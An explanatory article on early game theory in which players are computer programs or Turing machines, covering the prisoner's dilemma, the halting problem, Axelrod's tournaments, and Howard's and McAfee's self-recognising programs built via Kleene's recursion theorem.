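# Early game theory of players modelled as computer programs and Turing machines

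## What does it mean for a computer program to play a game?

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Its standard models list each player's possible actions and preferences and assume that everyone chooses rationally, but they do not describe how a player works out a move from the description of the game. Between the 1950s and the 1990s, a few economists and logicians replaced the rational player with a computer program or a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. Such a *machine player* is an algorithm that takes an input and outputs a move. The input may be a record of earlier rounds or the full text of the opposing program, and the two cases lead to very different results.

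Following this work takes a little game theory and a little of the theory of computation.

### Two small games

In a strategic game, all players choose an action at the same time, and the combination of actions determines each player's payoff. The most famous example is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed games of this form at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the name and the story, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Two suspects are held in separate cells, and each can stay silent (cooperate, C) or inform on the other (defect, D). The payoffs below come from Howard's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988), with Row's payoff listed first.

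| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row plays D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 from cooperating and 3 from defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. Row is one unit better off defecting in either case, so D *strictly dominates* C, and since the game is symmetric, the same is true for Column. Row can follow this argument without knowing anything about Column, including whether Column is rational. Yet if both players follow it, they get 1 each, when they could have gotten 2 each by cooperating.

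A *best response* is a choice that gives a player the highest payoff available against a given choice by the others. D is Row's best response to C because it yields 3 rather than 2. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the rest. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in the table, since a player who switches to cooperation drops from 1 to 0. From mutual cooperation, either player can move from 2 to 3 by defecting. When only one player cooperates, that player can move from 0 to 1 by defecting. Randomising does not help either, because a player who cooperates with probability *p* gets *p* units less on average than by always defecting, whatever the opponent does.

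The definition does not explain how players would arrive at an equilibrium. Osborne (2002), in *Nash Equilibrium*, assumes that each player has learned what to expect through long experience of playing the game against changing opponents. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, note that the concept contains no process of learning or reasoning. It identifies combinations of actions that are stable once reached.

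Some games have no such combination. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. Player 1 wins a dollar from player 2 if the sides match and loses a dollar if they differ.

| | Player 2 shows Head | Player 2 shows Tail |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 shows Head** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Player 1 shows Tail** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In every cell of the table, one player has lost and would have won by showing the other side, so the game has no Nash equilibrium in unrandomised moves. If the players may randomise, it has an equilibrium in which each shows Head half the time and has an expected payoff of 0. An ordinary deterministic program cannot randomise, because it returns the same move every time it receives the same input.

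A player's *minimax payoff* is the lowest payoff to which the opponents can hold that player when the player responds as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma, Row can get 3 if Column plays C but only 1 if Column plays D, so Row's minimax payoff is 1. Row's *maximin* payoff, the most that Row can guarantee without knowing Column's move, is also 1, because D guarantees 1 while C might yield 0. The two payoffs differ in matching pennies without randomisation. Player 1's minimax payoff is 1, since a player who knows the opponent's move can always win, but the maximin payoff is −1, since either move might lose when chosen blind. If the players may randomise, both payoffs are 0.

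The last game-theoretic idea comes from biology. John Maynard Smith and George Price imagined a population whose members meet, play and then reproduce in proportion to their payoffs. A type is *evolutionarily stable* if, once common, it earns more than any rare type that enters the population. In a population of defectors with a small share *e* of cooperators, a defector earns on average 1 + 2*e* per meeting and a cooperator earns 2*e*, so the cooperators die out. If the proportions are reversed, the rare defectors earn 3 − 2*e* and the common cooperators earn 2 − 2*e*, so the defectors spread. The size of the payoffs matters here, whereas in a single game between two people, Osborne's payoffs show only which outcomes a player prefers. With types this simple, the process leads to defection, as the dominance argument does.

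### Machines, numbers and the halting problem

Long before electronic computers, logicians wanted to know what a person could work out by following rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), a method is usually called "effective" or "mechanical" if it consists of finitely many exact instructions, reaches its result in finitely many steps, could in principle be carried out by a person with paper and pencil, and requires no insight or ingenuity.

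In 1936 Alan Turing defined this mathematically. A Turing machine has a tape of unlimited length divided into squares, each holding one symbol, and a head that reads one square at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states. Its current state and the symbol under the head determine what it writes, which way the head moves, and what state comes next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives an example with two states. In state 1 the machine writes 0, moves right and goes to state 2. In state 2 it writes 1, moves right and goes back to state 1, so it prints 0101… without ever stopping.

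To make such a machine play a game, a theorist writes the input on its tape and starts it. If the machine reaches a final state, it stops, and whatever it has printed is its move. The simplest player prints D and stops without reading its input.

*Church's thesis*, named after Alonzo Church, who reached an equivalent position independently in 1936, holds that Turing machines can carry out every mechanical procedure. Nobody can strictly prove this, because "mechanical procedure" is an informal idea. But no one has found a counterexample, and quite different definitions of computation have turned out to cover exactly the same functions. The thesis lets game theorists describe a program in ordinary English and trust that a machine for it exists, which is how Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, presents his proofs. It also lets them conclude that if no Turing machine can perform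 some task, no rule-following player can either, however fast or large. The model ignores limits of time and memory, so a proof that a machine can perform a task may still be useless in practice.

One machine can serve as input to another because a machine's instructions are text, and text can be turned into a number. A whole number that encodes a machine's full text is called its *Gödel number*, after Kurt Gödel, who coded logical formulas in this way. In his own scheme, Turing wrote the *i*-th state as D followed by *i* copies of A, and the *j*-th symbol as D followed by *j* copies of C (here C and D don't mean cooperate and defect). He then replaced A, C, D, L, R, N and the semicolon with the digits 1 to 7, where L, R and N stand for moving left, moving right and staying put. If 0, which also stands for a blank square, is symbol zero, the instruction "in state 1, reading 0, write 0, move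 right, go to state 2" becomes ;DADDRDAA, and then 731335311. Joining the numbers for all the instructions gives one long number that encodes the whole machine.

Turing used the coding to construct a *universal machine*, which takes the number of any machine *m* and any input *x*, and produces whatever *m* would produce on *x*. One part of its tape holds the instructions of *m*, and another holds a snapshot of *m*'s tape, head position and state. The universal machine finds the instruction that fits the latest snapshot, writes out the next snapshot and repeats. A program playing a game can therefore contain a simulator and use it to run its opponent's text.

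If *m* never stops on *x*, the universal machine simulating it never stops either. After a million steps, an observer may not know whether the simulation is about to stop or will run forever. The *halting problem* is the task of deciding, for every program and every input, whether the run will ever stop. A short proof shows that no machine can do this.

Suppose there were a machine H that, given the number of any machine *m* and any input *x*, always stopped and correctly printed "halts" if *m* halts on *x* and "runs for ever" if it doesn't. We could then build a second machine, K, that contains H. Given the number of a machine *m*, K uses H to check whether *m* halts when its input is its own number. If H prints "halts", K goes into an endless loop. If H prints "runs for ever", K stops. K is also a Turing machine, so it has a number *k*, and we can run K on *k*. If K stops, H must have printed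 "runs for ever" about this run, and if K never stops, H must have printed "halts". H is wrong in both cases, so no such machine can exist.

This is a *diagonal argument*, a proof that shows that a supposed universal machine fails by constructing an input that does the opposite of what the machine predicts. The name comes from a table with a row for every machine and a column for every machine's number. K differs from each row where that row meets the column for its own machine's number, along the diagonal. Later proofs that no machine can play rationally against every opponent use the same technique. The argument rules out only a single method that works in every case, and it is still obvious whether many individual programs stop.

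A program that never stops also makes no move, and the payoffs are defined only when every player has moved. Howard requires each program to answer within a fixed time or number of steps. Rubinstein instead gives each player a default action, which counts as the move if the machine runs forever or prints something that isn't a valid move. He calls this assumption arbitrary, but in some games the choice of default determines whether a machine that always responds well can exist.

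### What the program receives as input

The phrase "programs playing the prisoner's dilemma" can mean at least three different things, and a result about one may not hold for the others.

In the best-known arrangement, programs play a repeated game and see only the history of moves, not each other's instructions. Robert Axelrod ran two computer tournaments of this kind, published in 1980. Each pair of programs met 200 times in the first tournament and a random number of times in the second. TIT-FOR-TAT, which cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's previous move, did very well. At Howard's payoffs, two copies of it get 2 each in every round, or 400 each over 200 rounds. Howard describes TIT-FOR-TAT as evolutionarily stable, but it does not quite meet the strict definition given above, because a program that always cooperates also earns 400 against it and does not die out.

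If both players know the number of rounds in advance, they defect in every round of every Nash equilibrium. If the game has no fixed end, the threat of punishment can sustain cooperation. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for good. A player who defects first gets 3 once and at most 1 per round afterwards, instead of 2 in every round. The threat works because 2 is more than the minimax payoff of 1. The "folk theorems" of repeated games generalise this by showing that, when players care about their long-run average payoff, any feasible payoffs that give everyone at least the minimax payoff can arise in some Nash equilibrium.

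In a *code-reading game*, each player submits a program, each program receives the other's text, and the programs' outputs are the moves. There may be no history. Howard credits the idea to Ken Binmore, who suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers written on their foreheads. In Howard's version, programs never recognise an individual they have met before, but they can recognise a *type*, meaning any player with the same program. Howard counts stored data as part of a program's text, so a program that stores data about past games changes its type.

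Types are restricted to programs here because, as Rubinstein points out, they cannot include every possible rule for responding to other types. Suppose there are three types, and every rule that assigns C or D to each of them is itself a type. There are eight such rules, so there must be more than three types. With *n* types there are 2ⁿ rules, and rules still outnumber types when there are infinitely many types. Programs avoid this problem because each has a finite text, so all of them fit on a single numbered list, and many conceivable rules have no program. Rubinstein also stresses how much the set-up assumes. In an ordinary equilibrium a player may know what the opponent does, perhaps from watching, but here the player has the opponent's entire decision procedure.

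When programs can read each other's code, "best response" can also mean two things. A program's move can be the best reply to the opponent's move, or the program itself can be the best reply to the opponent's program. The dominance argument for defecting changes Row's move while holding Column's fixed, so it does not cover cases where changing Row's code also changes Column's move. Programs that recognise copies of themselves take advantage of such cases.

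A *finite automaton* has limited memory, with a fixed number of internal states and no tape to write on. In the repeated game, it plays the move attached to its current state, observes the opponent's move and passes to another state. The threat described above, cooperating until the first defection, needs only two states. No finite automaton can follow a plan such as C, D, C, D, D, C, D, D, D, in which each run of defections is longer than the last, because that requires counting without limit. Like Axelrod's programs, these automata observe the opponent's moves but not its text; they differ from Turing machines in how much they can remember. Abraham Neyman showed that capping the number of states can restore near-cooperation even in a long game with a known end.

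### Main works, 1957–2004

- **1957:** Michael Rabin, "Effective Computability of Winning Strategies", on games with a winning strategy that no machine can compute.
- **1980:** Robert Axelrod, "Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma" and its sequel, on the two tournaments.
- **1984:** R. Preston McAfee, "Effective Computability in Economic Decisions", an unpublished paper with the first self-recognising program in this literature.
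- **1985:** Abraham Neyman, "Bounded Complexity Justifies Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma".
- **1987 and 1988:** Ken Binmore, "Modeling Rational Players", in two parts.
- **1988:** J. V. Howard, "Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma", which reached McAfee's result independently.
- **1988:** Dilip Abreu and Ariel Rubinstein, "The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata".
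- **1990:** Luca Anderlini, "Some Notes on Church's Thesis and the Theory of Games".
- **1992:** David Canning, "Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium".
- **1998:** Ariel Rubinstein, *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, a book of lectures covering both automata and Turing machines.
- **2004:** Moshe Tennenholtz, "Program equilibrium".

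## Why did theorists replace rational players with machines?

Game theorists usually assume that the players are rational, that each player knows this, that each knows the others know it, and so on without end. As Howard points out, this assumption has no clear meaning until someone defines "rational", and game theory is supposed to provide that definition. He thinks the theory has found one for zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, but not for other games. Theorists could avoid the problem by using machines as players, because they can specify exactly what a program does without first deciding whether it is rational.

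### Holmes and Moriarty

The Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern described the difficulty in a 1935 essay on perfect foresight and economic equilibrium. Economists often assumed that people in equilibrium foresee the future correctly. Morgenstern objected that the future depends on what other people do, which depends on what they foresee. In his example, taken from a Sherlock Holmes story, Holmes leaves London on the train to Dover, pursued by Professor Moriarty, who wants to kill him. Holmes expects Moriarty to hire a faster train and catch him at Dover, so he gets off on the way, at Canterbury, and escapes. A cleverer Moriarty would have foreseen this and gone to Canterbury, but a cleverer Holmes would have foreseen that and stayed on to Dover, and so on.

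More intelligence does not help here, because each further step of foresight reverses the decision and there is always another step. Morgenstern concluded that only an arbitrary decision could end the chain, and that perfect foresight was incompatible with equilibrium. Two years later Friedrich Hayek argued that correct foresight is what defines equilibrium, not a precondition for reaching it. This preserves the concept of equilibrium but does not explain how people come to have the right expectations.

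In 1944 Morgenstern and John von Neumann treated Moriarty's chase of Holmes as a zero-sum game and let both men randomise. With the payoffs they chose, Moriarty goes to Dover with probability 60% and Holmes gets off at Canterbury with probability 60%. These probabilities give each man the best average result he can guarantee, even if the other knows them. But if Holmes knows Moriarty's probabilities, he does equally well at either station and has no particular reason to randomise. Sugden (1991), in *Rational Choice*, notes more generally that a player who maximises expected payoff never strictly prefers a mixture of two actions to both of the actions in it.

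Sugden also explains what theorists mean by *common knowledge of rationality*. The players have common knowledge of the game's description, of every theorem that anyone can prove about it, and of the fact that each player maximises expected payoff given some probabilities for the opponent's choices. So if someone can prove what Holmes must do, Moriarty knows the proof too. If reasoning singles out one choice for each player, those choices must therefore form a Nash equilibrium. But a game can have exactly one Nash equilibrium without the players having any argument that they must play it.

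Holmes, for instance, can justify getting off at Canterbury by expecting Moriarty at Dover. Moriarty would go to Dover if he expected Holmes there. Holmes would go to Dover if he expected Moriarty at Canterbury, and Moriarty would go to Canterbury if he expected Holmes to get off there, which is where the chain began. The chain can repeat forever without contradiction, but so can a similar one that has Holmes staying on to Dover, and neither chain gives him a reason to believe it over the other.

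Sugden compares this with forecasting rain. Meteorologists may disagree, but they can all draw on climate records, current air pressures and a theory of the weather. A player who knows only that the opponent is rational has no comparable basis for a prediction. Sugden attributes essentially this argument to Ken Binmore, who used it to question whether common knowledge of rationality is a meaningful assumption.

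### What happens after a move no rational player makes?

Games in which players move in turn raise a further problem, because a move can reveal something about the player who made it. In *Modeling Rational Players*, Binmore (1987) wrote that one could easily name at least ten rival notions of equilibrium for such games, each with a serious claim to be the right one. Candidates at the time included Reinhard Selten's perfect equilibrium, Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium, and David Kreps and Robert Wilson's sequential equilibrium.

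Binmore also questioned *backward induction*, the method of solving a game from its last move to its first. His example was the centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981. Two players take turns choosing whether to stop the game or continue, and their combined winnings grow each time one of them continues. In Sugden's three-move version, player A moves first and third, and player B moves second. A player who continues pays £1 to the bank, which then pays the other player £10.

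| How the game ends | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|
| A stops at the first move | £0 | £0 |
| A continues, B stops | −£1 | £10 |
| A and B continue, A stops | £9 | £9 |
| A, B and A all continue | £8 | £19 |

At the third move, A gets £9 by stopping and £8 by continuing, so a rational A stops. B can foresee this at the second move, so B expects £9 from continuing and £10 from stopping, and stops. A can foresee that too, so at the first move A expects £0 from stopping and a loss of £1 from continuing. A stops at once and both players leave with nothing, although they could have had £9 each.

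The loss can be much larger in a longer game. *The Centipede Game* (Rasmusen, 2009) describes a version, adapted from Rosenthal, that can last 100 rounds. The first player can take a plate with one coin on it, leaving the other player an empty plate, or push both plates across the table. Each push adds a coin to both plates, so by round 50 they hold 50 and 49 coins. By backward induction, the first player should still take the single coin in round 1.

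The weak point is A's reason for stopping in Sugden's game, which is to avoid the £1 loss that would follow if A continued and B then stopped. B gets to move only if A continues, and by the same argument a rational A never does. So if A does continue, B might conclude that A is irrational and may also continue at the third move. If B thinks A will do so with probability *p*, continuing is worth 19*p* + 9(1 − *p*) = 9 + 10*p* to B, which is more than the £10 from stopping whenever *p* is above 1/10. If A expects B's *p* to be above 1/10, A should therefore continue, and can then collect £9 by stopping at the third move.

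But if continuing is a clever move, it is not a sign that A is irrational. B should then expect A to stop at the third move, and so should stop at the second, which makes A's decision to continue a mistake. Theorists can escape this circle only by assuming something about how irrational players behave. Selten's theory treats unexpected moves as random slips, so a slip at the first move gives B no reason to expect another at the third. Sugden notes that this supports backward induction, but that many commentators, including Binmore, find it unconvincing as psychology.

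About a decade later, Binmore restated his criticism in *Rationality and Backward Induction*. A rational player stays on the recommended path because of what would happen if he left it. But leaving it would be irrational, and the other players would be foolish to ignore that evidence of irrationality when they responded. A model of a player must therefore be "rich enough to encompass irrational behavior as well as rational behavior". Binmore also argued that game theorists had been too quick to dismiss Nash equilibria that backward induction rules out. Sugden's game has one such equilibrium, in which A stops at once and B would continue with probability 1/10 if given the chance. If A continued and then stopped at the third move, A would get −1 × 9/10 + 9 × 1/10 = 0 on average, the same as by stopping immediately, so rationality doesn't require A to stop at once, even though A does so in this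 equilibrium.

Robert Aumann defended the backward-induction outcome. His *On the Centipede Game* (1998) shows that the first player stops at once if it is common knowledge at the start that the players will choose rationally at every point the game actually reaches. Binmore had accepted that an earlier theorem of Aumann's followed from its premises, but objected that it left out what would happen after a deviation. He argued that the first player needs some view about that to judge whether stopping is better than continuing. Sugden goes further and concludes that common knowledge of rationality cannot hold in some games.

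If B is a program, however, its instructions determine what it would do after A continues, because they cover any input, including a record of moves that no rational opponent would make. A program can also play badly, so the model covers irrational players as well as rational ones.

Dekel did not think this was a reason to prefer machines. In *Discussion of "Foundations of game theory"*, a reply to a later paper by Binmore, he agreed that common knowledge of rationality implies neither Nash equilibrium nor backward induction. But he argued that choosing a particular kind of machine is itself an assumption, and that it rests on intuition as much as a psychological assumption does. He also pointed out that theorists could keep the traditional theory and treat finite automata as ordinary players who prefer simple strategies. His objection is strong if machines are meant to describe how people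 think, but it matters less for Howard, who used programs to make a philosophical argument precise.

### Must identical reasoners choose alike?

Howard was interested in an argument for cooperating in a single prisoner's dilemma, which Anatol Rapoport had put forward in *Two-Person Game Theory* (1966). Row knows that Column is equally rational, has the same information and is in the same situation. Column will therefore make the same choice as Row, just as two good students will get the same answer to the same sum. This rules out the two outcomes in which the players choose differently. If Row cooperates, both get 2, and if Row defects, both get 1, so Row should cooperate.

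Rapoport did not press the argument strongly and later supported a different solution, Nigel Howard's metagame analysis. Douglas Hofstadter revived the argument in *Scientific American* in 1983, though most of the players in his tournament defected.

The dominance argument holds Column's move fixed, but Rapoport's lets it change with Row's, even though the prisoners are in separate cells and cannot influence each other. Rapoport also assumed that the problem has only one rational answer. If both moves were rational, two perfectly rational players could choose differently.

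Howard compares this with other cases in which people seem to act in order to bring about something that their action does not cause:

- A. J. Ayer's Calvinist believes that God has already decided who is saved, and abstains from sin in order to have been saved.
- In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put a million pounds in a box only if the predictor expected the chooser to open that box alone. The chooser leaves a second box closed so that the million will already be there.
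- A citizen votes in an election that one vote almost certainly won't decide, on the grounds that many people with similar inclinations will then vote as well.

Philosophers disagree about whether such reasoning is ever sound, and the dispute soon leads to free will, determinism and backward causation. Howard wanted to avoid these "murky waters", as he called them, so he modelled the prisoner's dilemma with computer programs in place of people. He had used the same approach in a 1975 paper on statistical inference. His model of the dilemma doesn't assume that the players are rational, or even that a rational choice exists.

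The puzzling step in Rapoport's argument becomes an ordinary fact when the players are programs. Two copies of a deterministic program produce the same output from the same input, though neither run affects the other. There is no need to ask whether a program could have chosen differently. If anyone makes a free choice, it is the programmer, who writes the program before the game begins.

### Axelrod's programs

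Howard credits Robert Axelrod with the idea of having programs play games instead of people. For the first of the two tournaments described earlier, Axelrod recruited mainly game theory experts from psychology, political science, economics, sociology and mathematics. According to *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980), they submitted decision rules for the repeated game. The experts did not have to agree on what was rational, because each wrote a complete rule and the computer scored every pairing, including each program against a copy of itself.

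The results show that judging a program by whether it beats its opponent can be misleading. TIT-FOR-TAT, which Rapoport submitted, had the highest total in almost all the tournaments, although it can never outscore the program it is playing because it defects only after the other program has defected. At Howard's payoffs, a program that always defects gets 3 + 199 = 202 points against it over 200 rounds, while TIT-FOR-TAT gets 199. But two programs that always defect get only 200 each against one another, half of what two copies of TIT-FOR-TAT get. Axelrod concluded that even a self-interested player has reason to cooperate as long as the other side does, to be somewhat forgiving, and to be optimistic about how the other side will respond.

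J. Graaskamp, one of Axelrod's entrants, submitted a program that used its opponent's first 56 moves to check whether it was playing a copy of itself, and adjusted its play accordingly. This is close to what Rapoport's argument requires, since Row has to know that Column reasons in the same way. But a single game has no earlier moves to examine, so the players need some other source of information about each other.

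### Exchanging Gödel numbers

Binmore's solution was to have the machines exchange Gödel numbers before play, which turns any game into one where they can read each other's code. The second part of his *Modeling Rational Players* (1988) describes the wider project as working out what is involved in modelling "rational players" as computing machines.

Replacing rational players with machines let theorists assume that players know each other's algorithms, rather than that they know each other to be rational. The assumption about rationality was an endless series of statements about who knows what, all of which used the word "rational" without defining it. A player who knows the opponent's algorithm has a finite text to work from, and that text includes the instructions for responding to the player's own program. The new assumption also applies equally well to a foolish opponent.

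Howard warns that players who know each other's algorithms cannot necessarily predict each other's moves. Morgenstern's regress can return when two programs each try to simulate the other and never finish. Binmore himself used the exchange to argue that no machine can be perfectly rational. The set-up belongs to what he called the *eductive* side of game theory, in which players reach equilibrium by reasoning about one another. On the *evolutive* side, they reach it by trial, imitation, learning or selection.

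Biologists had suggested that individuals with conflicting interests may cooperate if they recognise a close relative or someone they are playing repeatedly. Howard presents the exchange as a third way for players to recognise each other, since two programs that read each other's code don't need to be related or to have played before.

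## How can a program recognise a copy of itself?

A *self-recognising program* decides, in finite time, whether another program's text is identical to its own. In a prisoner's dilemma, such a program could cooperate with its copies and defect against everyone else. In Howard's game, each program receives its opponent's text but not its own, so it isn't obvious that a self-recognising program can exist.

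A program cannot recognise a copy of itself in the most natural way, by comparing its input with a stored copy of its own text, because it cannot contain a full copy of that text. Suppose the program reads: if the input is "…", print C, otherwise print D. The text between the quotation marks would have to be the whole program, including the words outside the quotation marks. If those words take up 40 characters, the quotation would have to be at least 40 characters longer than itself. Lengthening the quotation does not help, because it lengthens the program by at least as much.

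The difficulty disappears if the rules of the game give each program access to its own text. In Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the programming language includes a term, MYPROGRAM, that stands for the text of the program containing it. Tennenholtz credits John von Neumann, in a 1945 report on computer design, with the idea that a program can be both a set of instructions and a file that programs can read. Howard's program is also both, but it has to produce its own text.

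### Instructions followed by their own quotation

Howard's solution was to store only half of the program and use that half twice. He first wrote the algorithm in English, as 74 words of instructions followed by the same 74 words in quotation marks. In paraphrase, the instructions are:

1. Check that the other algorithm begins with the text quoted at the end of these instructions.
2. Check that the rest of it is the same text again, in quotation marks.
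3. If it passes both checks, announce that the two algorithms are the same. Otherwise, announce that they are different.

A last sentence then introduces the quotation. If we call all 74 words T, the whole algorithm is T"T". The quotation contains only T, not itself, so it doesn't have to be longer than itself. The algorithm can still check all 148 words, because the second half should be the first half in quotation marks.

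An exact copy begins with T and continues with "T", so it passes both checks. Any other text differs from T"T" somewhere. It fails the first check if the difference is in the first 74 words, and the second if the difference comes later. Extra words at the end also make it fail.

Suppose someone replaces the word "declare" with "announce" throughout both halves of Howard's algorithm. The new algorithm has the form U"U" and recognises its own copies. But the two algorithms don't recognise each other, because Howard's compares its input with T and the new one compares its input with U. Using its own quotation as the standard matters because an algorithm that checked only whether its input was some text followed by the same text in quotation marks would also accept *Print D. "Print D."*, which always defects.

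The procedure always ends because it only compares texts. It can stop at the first difference, and it never has to read more than one word past the length of its own text, so it would need at most 149 words of an opponent a million words long. It never runs the opponent, so it ends even if the opponent would run forever.

### Howard's BASIC program

In an appendix, Howard gave a 37-line version in BASIC, a programming language widely used on home computers at the time. Lines 10 to 180 contain the instructions, lines 190 to 360 repeat them in order, each after the word DATA, and line 370 is END. The computer does not execute the contents of a DATA line, but the program can fetch them as text with the command READ. The DATA lines therefore serve the same purpose as the quotation in the English version.

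The program goes through its 18 stored lines twice. On the first pass, it puts a line number in front of each stored line and compares the result with the next line of the other program. On the second pass, it continues the numbering and also inserts the word DATA.

| Stored text | Line expected on the first pass | Line expected on the second pass |
|---|---|---|
| linenum = 0 | 10 linenum = 0 | 190 DATA linenum = 0 |
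| REPEAT | 60 REPEAT | 240 DATA REPEAT |
| STOP | 180 STOP | 360 DATA STOP |

Each pass starts with the command RESTORE, which takes the program back to its first DATA line, and ends when the program reaches the stored line containing only the word STOP. After the second pass, the program checks that the other program's next line is 370 END. It prints "Different Program" and stops at the first mismatch. If all 37 lines match, it prints "Same Program".

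A programmer could turn this into a player by replacing the two messages with the moves D and C. The DATA lines would need the same changes, or the program would no longer recognise its own copies.

A modern language can join pieces of text more easily, so the program can be much shorter:

```
t = "…"
mine = "t = " + quote(t) + newline + t
if opponent == mine then play C else play D
```

The dots stand for the text of the second and third lines, and quote(t) gives that text in quotation marks, exactly as it appears in the first line. The second line rebuilds the first line from *t*, then adds a line break and *t*. The result, *mine*, is the program's complete text, which the third line compares with the opponent's.

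Later papers often shorten this further. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, call the program CliqueBot because it cooperates only with a "clique" of identical programs. In their pseudocode, it cooperates if the opponent's text equals CliqueBot. This shorthand works because of a theorem that they trace to a 1938 paper by the logician Stephen Kleene.

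### Kleene's recursion theorem

Let *f* be any mechanical procedure that takes two inputs. Kleene's *recursion theorem* states that there is a program *e* that does the same thing on every input *x* as *f* does on *e* and *x*:

*e*(*x*) = *f*(*e*, *x*)

If *f* never stops on *e* and *x*, then *e* never stops on *x*. The theorem lets a programmer write a program as if it already had its own text as an input, and guarantees that a real program with the same behaviour exists.

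Nakayama, in *Mutual Cooperation and Unilateral Altruism in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, uses the theorem to prove that a self-recognising program exists, but doesn't write one out. Let *f*(*e*, *x*) be C if *x* and *e* are the same Gödel number and D otherwise. A machine can compare two numbers, so *f* is a mechanical procedure. The theorem then gives a program *e* that prints C when its input is *e* and D for every other input.

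The proof of the theorem also explains how to construct *e*. It uses a procedure, build(*p*, *d*), that takes a program *p* and some data *d* and produces the text of a new program. When the new program receives an input *x*, it runs *p* on *d* and *x*. The construction then has three steps:

1. Write a program *q* that takes two inputs, *d* and *x*. It works out the text build(*d*, *d*) and then runs *f* on that text and *x*.
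2. Let *e* be build(*q*, *q*), which is *q* with its own text inserted as data.
3. Run *e* on any *x*. It runs *q* on *q* and *x*, so *q* works out build(*q*, *q*), which is *e*, and then runs *f* on *e* and *x*.

The text of *q* appears twice in *e*, once as instructions and once as data, just as T does in Howard's algorithm. Inserting data into a program is a mechanical task, so any language that can express every mechanical procedure can express *q*. Self-recognition therefore does not depend on a special feature of English or BASIC.

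The same idea works for players that are not programs. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) represents players as formulas of arithmetic, which can refer to themselves through the diagonal lemma, a counterpart of Kleene's theorem. The paper informally calls both techniques "quining".

Nakayama notes that if *f* always gives an answer, infinitely many programs satisfy the equation, so there are infinitely many self-recognising programs. Each plays D against all the others. Howard points out that a programmer could also modify his algorithm to produce two different programs that recognise each other but not themselves.

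The theorem does not guarantee that *e* will stop. If *f*(*e*, *x*) means "run *x* on *e* and print whatever it prints", *e* runs forever whenever *x* runs forever on *e*. A self-recognising program always stops because its *f* only compares two texts.

### Same text or same behaviour?

No program can, in general, tell whether another program with different code acts the same way it does, because this would require solving the halting problem.

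Suppose a program J could always decide whether another program prints D on every input. For any machine *m* and input *x*, we can write a new program that ignores its own input, runs *m* on *x* and then prints D. This program prints D on every input if *m* stops on *x*, and otherwise never prints anything. Running J on it would therefore decide whether *m* stops on *x*, which no machine can do in every case.

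*Rice's theorem* extends this result to every property of input–output behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Nakayama uses it to show that a program cannot always decide whether another program computes the same function as itself, but it can decide whether the other program's text is the same as its own.

Two programs can therefore behave identically without recognising each other. Suppose someone adds a blank line to the end of the three-line program above, without changing the text stored in *t*. The altered program still builds the original text and compares its opponent's text with that. It gives the same answer as the original on every input, playing C against the original and D against everything else, including its own copies. The original plays D against the altered program because the extra line makes their texts differ. Nakayama proves that every self-recognising program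 has a counterpart like this, which he calls "self-sacrificing" because it cooperates with an opponent that is certain to defect.

A program can recognise more than exact copies of itself if it has a mechanical test for the differences it should ignore. Nakayama defines two programs as *kin* if they descend from a common ancestor, for example by the addition of redundant instructions in a way that a machine can check. He assumes that a descendant never has a smaller Gödel number than its ancestor, so a machine has only finitely many possible ancestors to test. For programs 40 and 65, it needs to test only those numbered up to 40. By Kleene's theorem, there is then a program that plays C against its kin and D against all other programs.

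Different families of these programs still do not recognise each other, and no program can identify all of them. A program that first runs *m* on *x* and then checks whether its opponent is kin works only if *m* stops on *x*, so a machine that could identify every working program of this kind would solve the halting problem. Nakayama instead derives the result from Rice's theorem, but the theorem does not quite apply, because whether a program recognises itself depends on its text as well as its behaviour. The program with the blank line behaves exactly like the original, yet only the original recognises itself.

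### Recognising a twin from its moves

The programs in Axelrod's tournaments could see only the record of play, but they too could gain from recognising a copy of themselves, because each program played one. According to *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025), the first tournament had 14 entries, which also played against an opponent that moved at random.

The documentation of the Axelrod library, which recreates the tournament entries in code, quotes Axelrod's description of how James Graaskamp's entry tested whether it was playing a copy of itself. The program played TIT-FOR-TAT for 50 moves, defected on move 51 and then played TIT-FOR-TAT for five more. It then checked whether its opponent seemed to be a copy of itself, TIT-FOR-TAT, the random player or a program called ANALOGY from a preliminary tournament. It defected for good against the random player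 and played TIT-FOR-TAT against the other three. Against any other opponent, it defected at random every 5 to 15 moves, which was meant to go undetected.

Graaskamp's program tests its opponent by defecting on move 51. If the opponent is a copy, both defect on that move, and since each then repeats the other's previous move, they keep defecting through move 56. TIT-FOR-TAT cooperates on move 51 and retaliates on move 52, after which the two programs take turns defecting. The test can therefore distinguish a copy from TIT-FOR-TAT, but it cannot rule out a program that imitates the copy for 56 moves and behaves differently on the 57th. It also takes time and sacrifices some cooperation. The program came ninth, although that result also reflects its play against all the other entries.

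### McAfee's earlier discovery

R. Preston McAfee, an economist at the University of Western Ontario, found a self-recognising program four years before Howard published his. McAfee described it in "Effective Computability in Economic Decisions", an unpublished paper dated May 1984. Howard learned of the paper just before his own article went to press in *Theory and Decision*, and he added a note saying that McAfee had independently established both the result and its application to the prisoner's dilemma.

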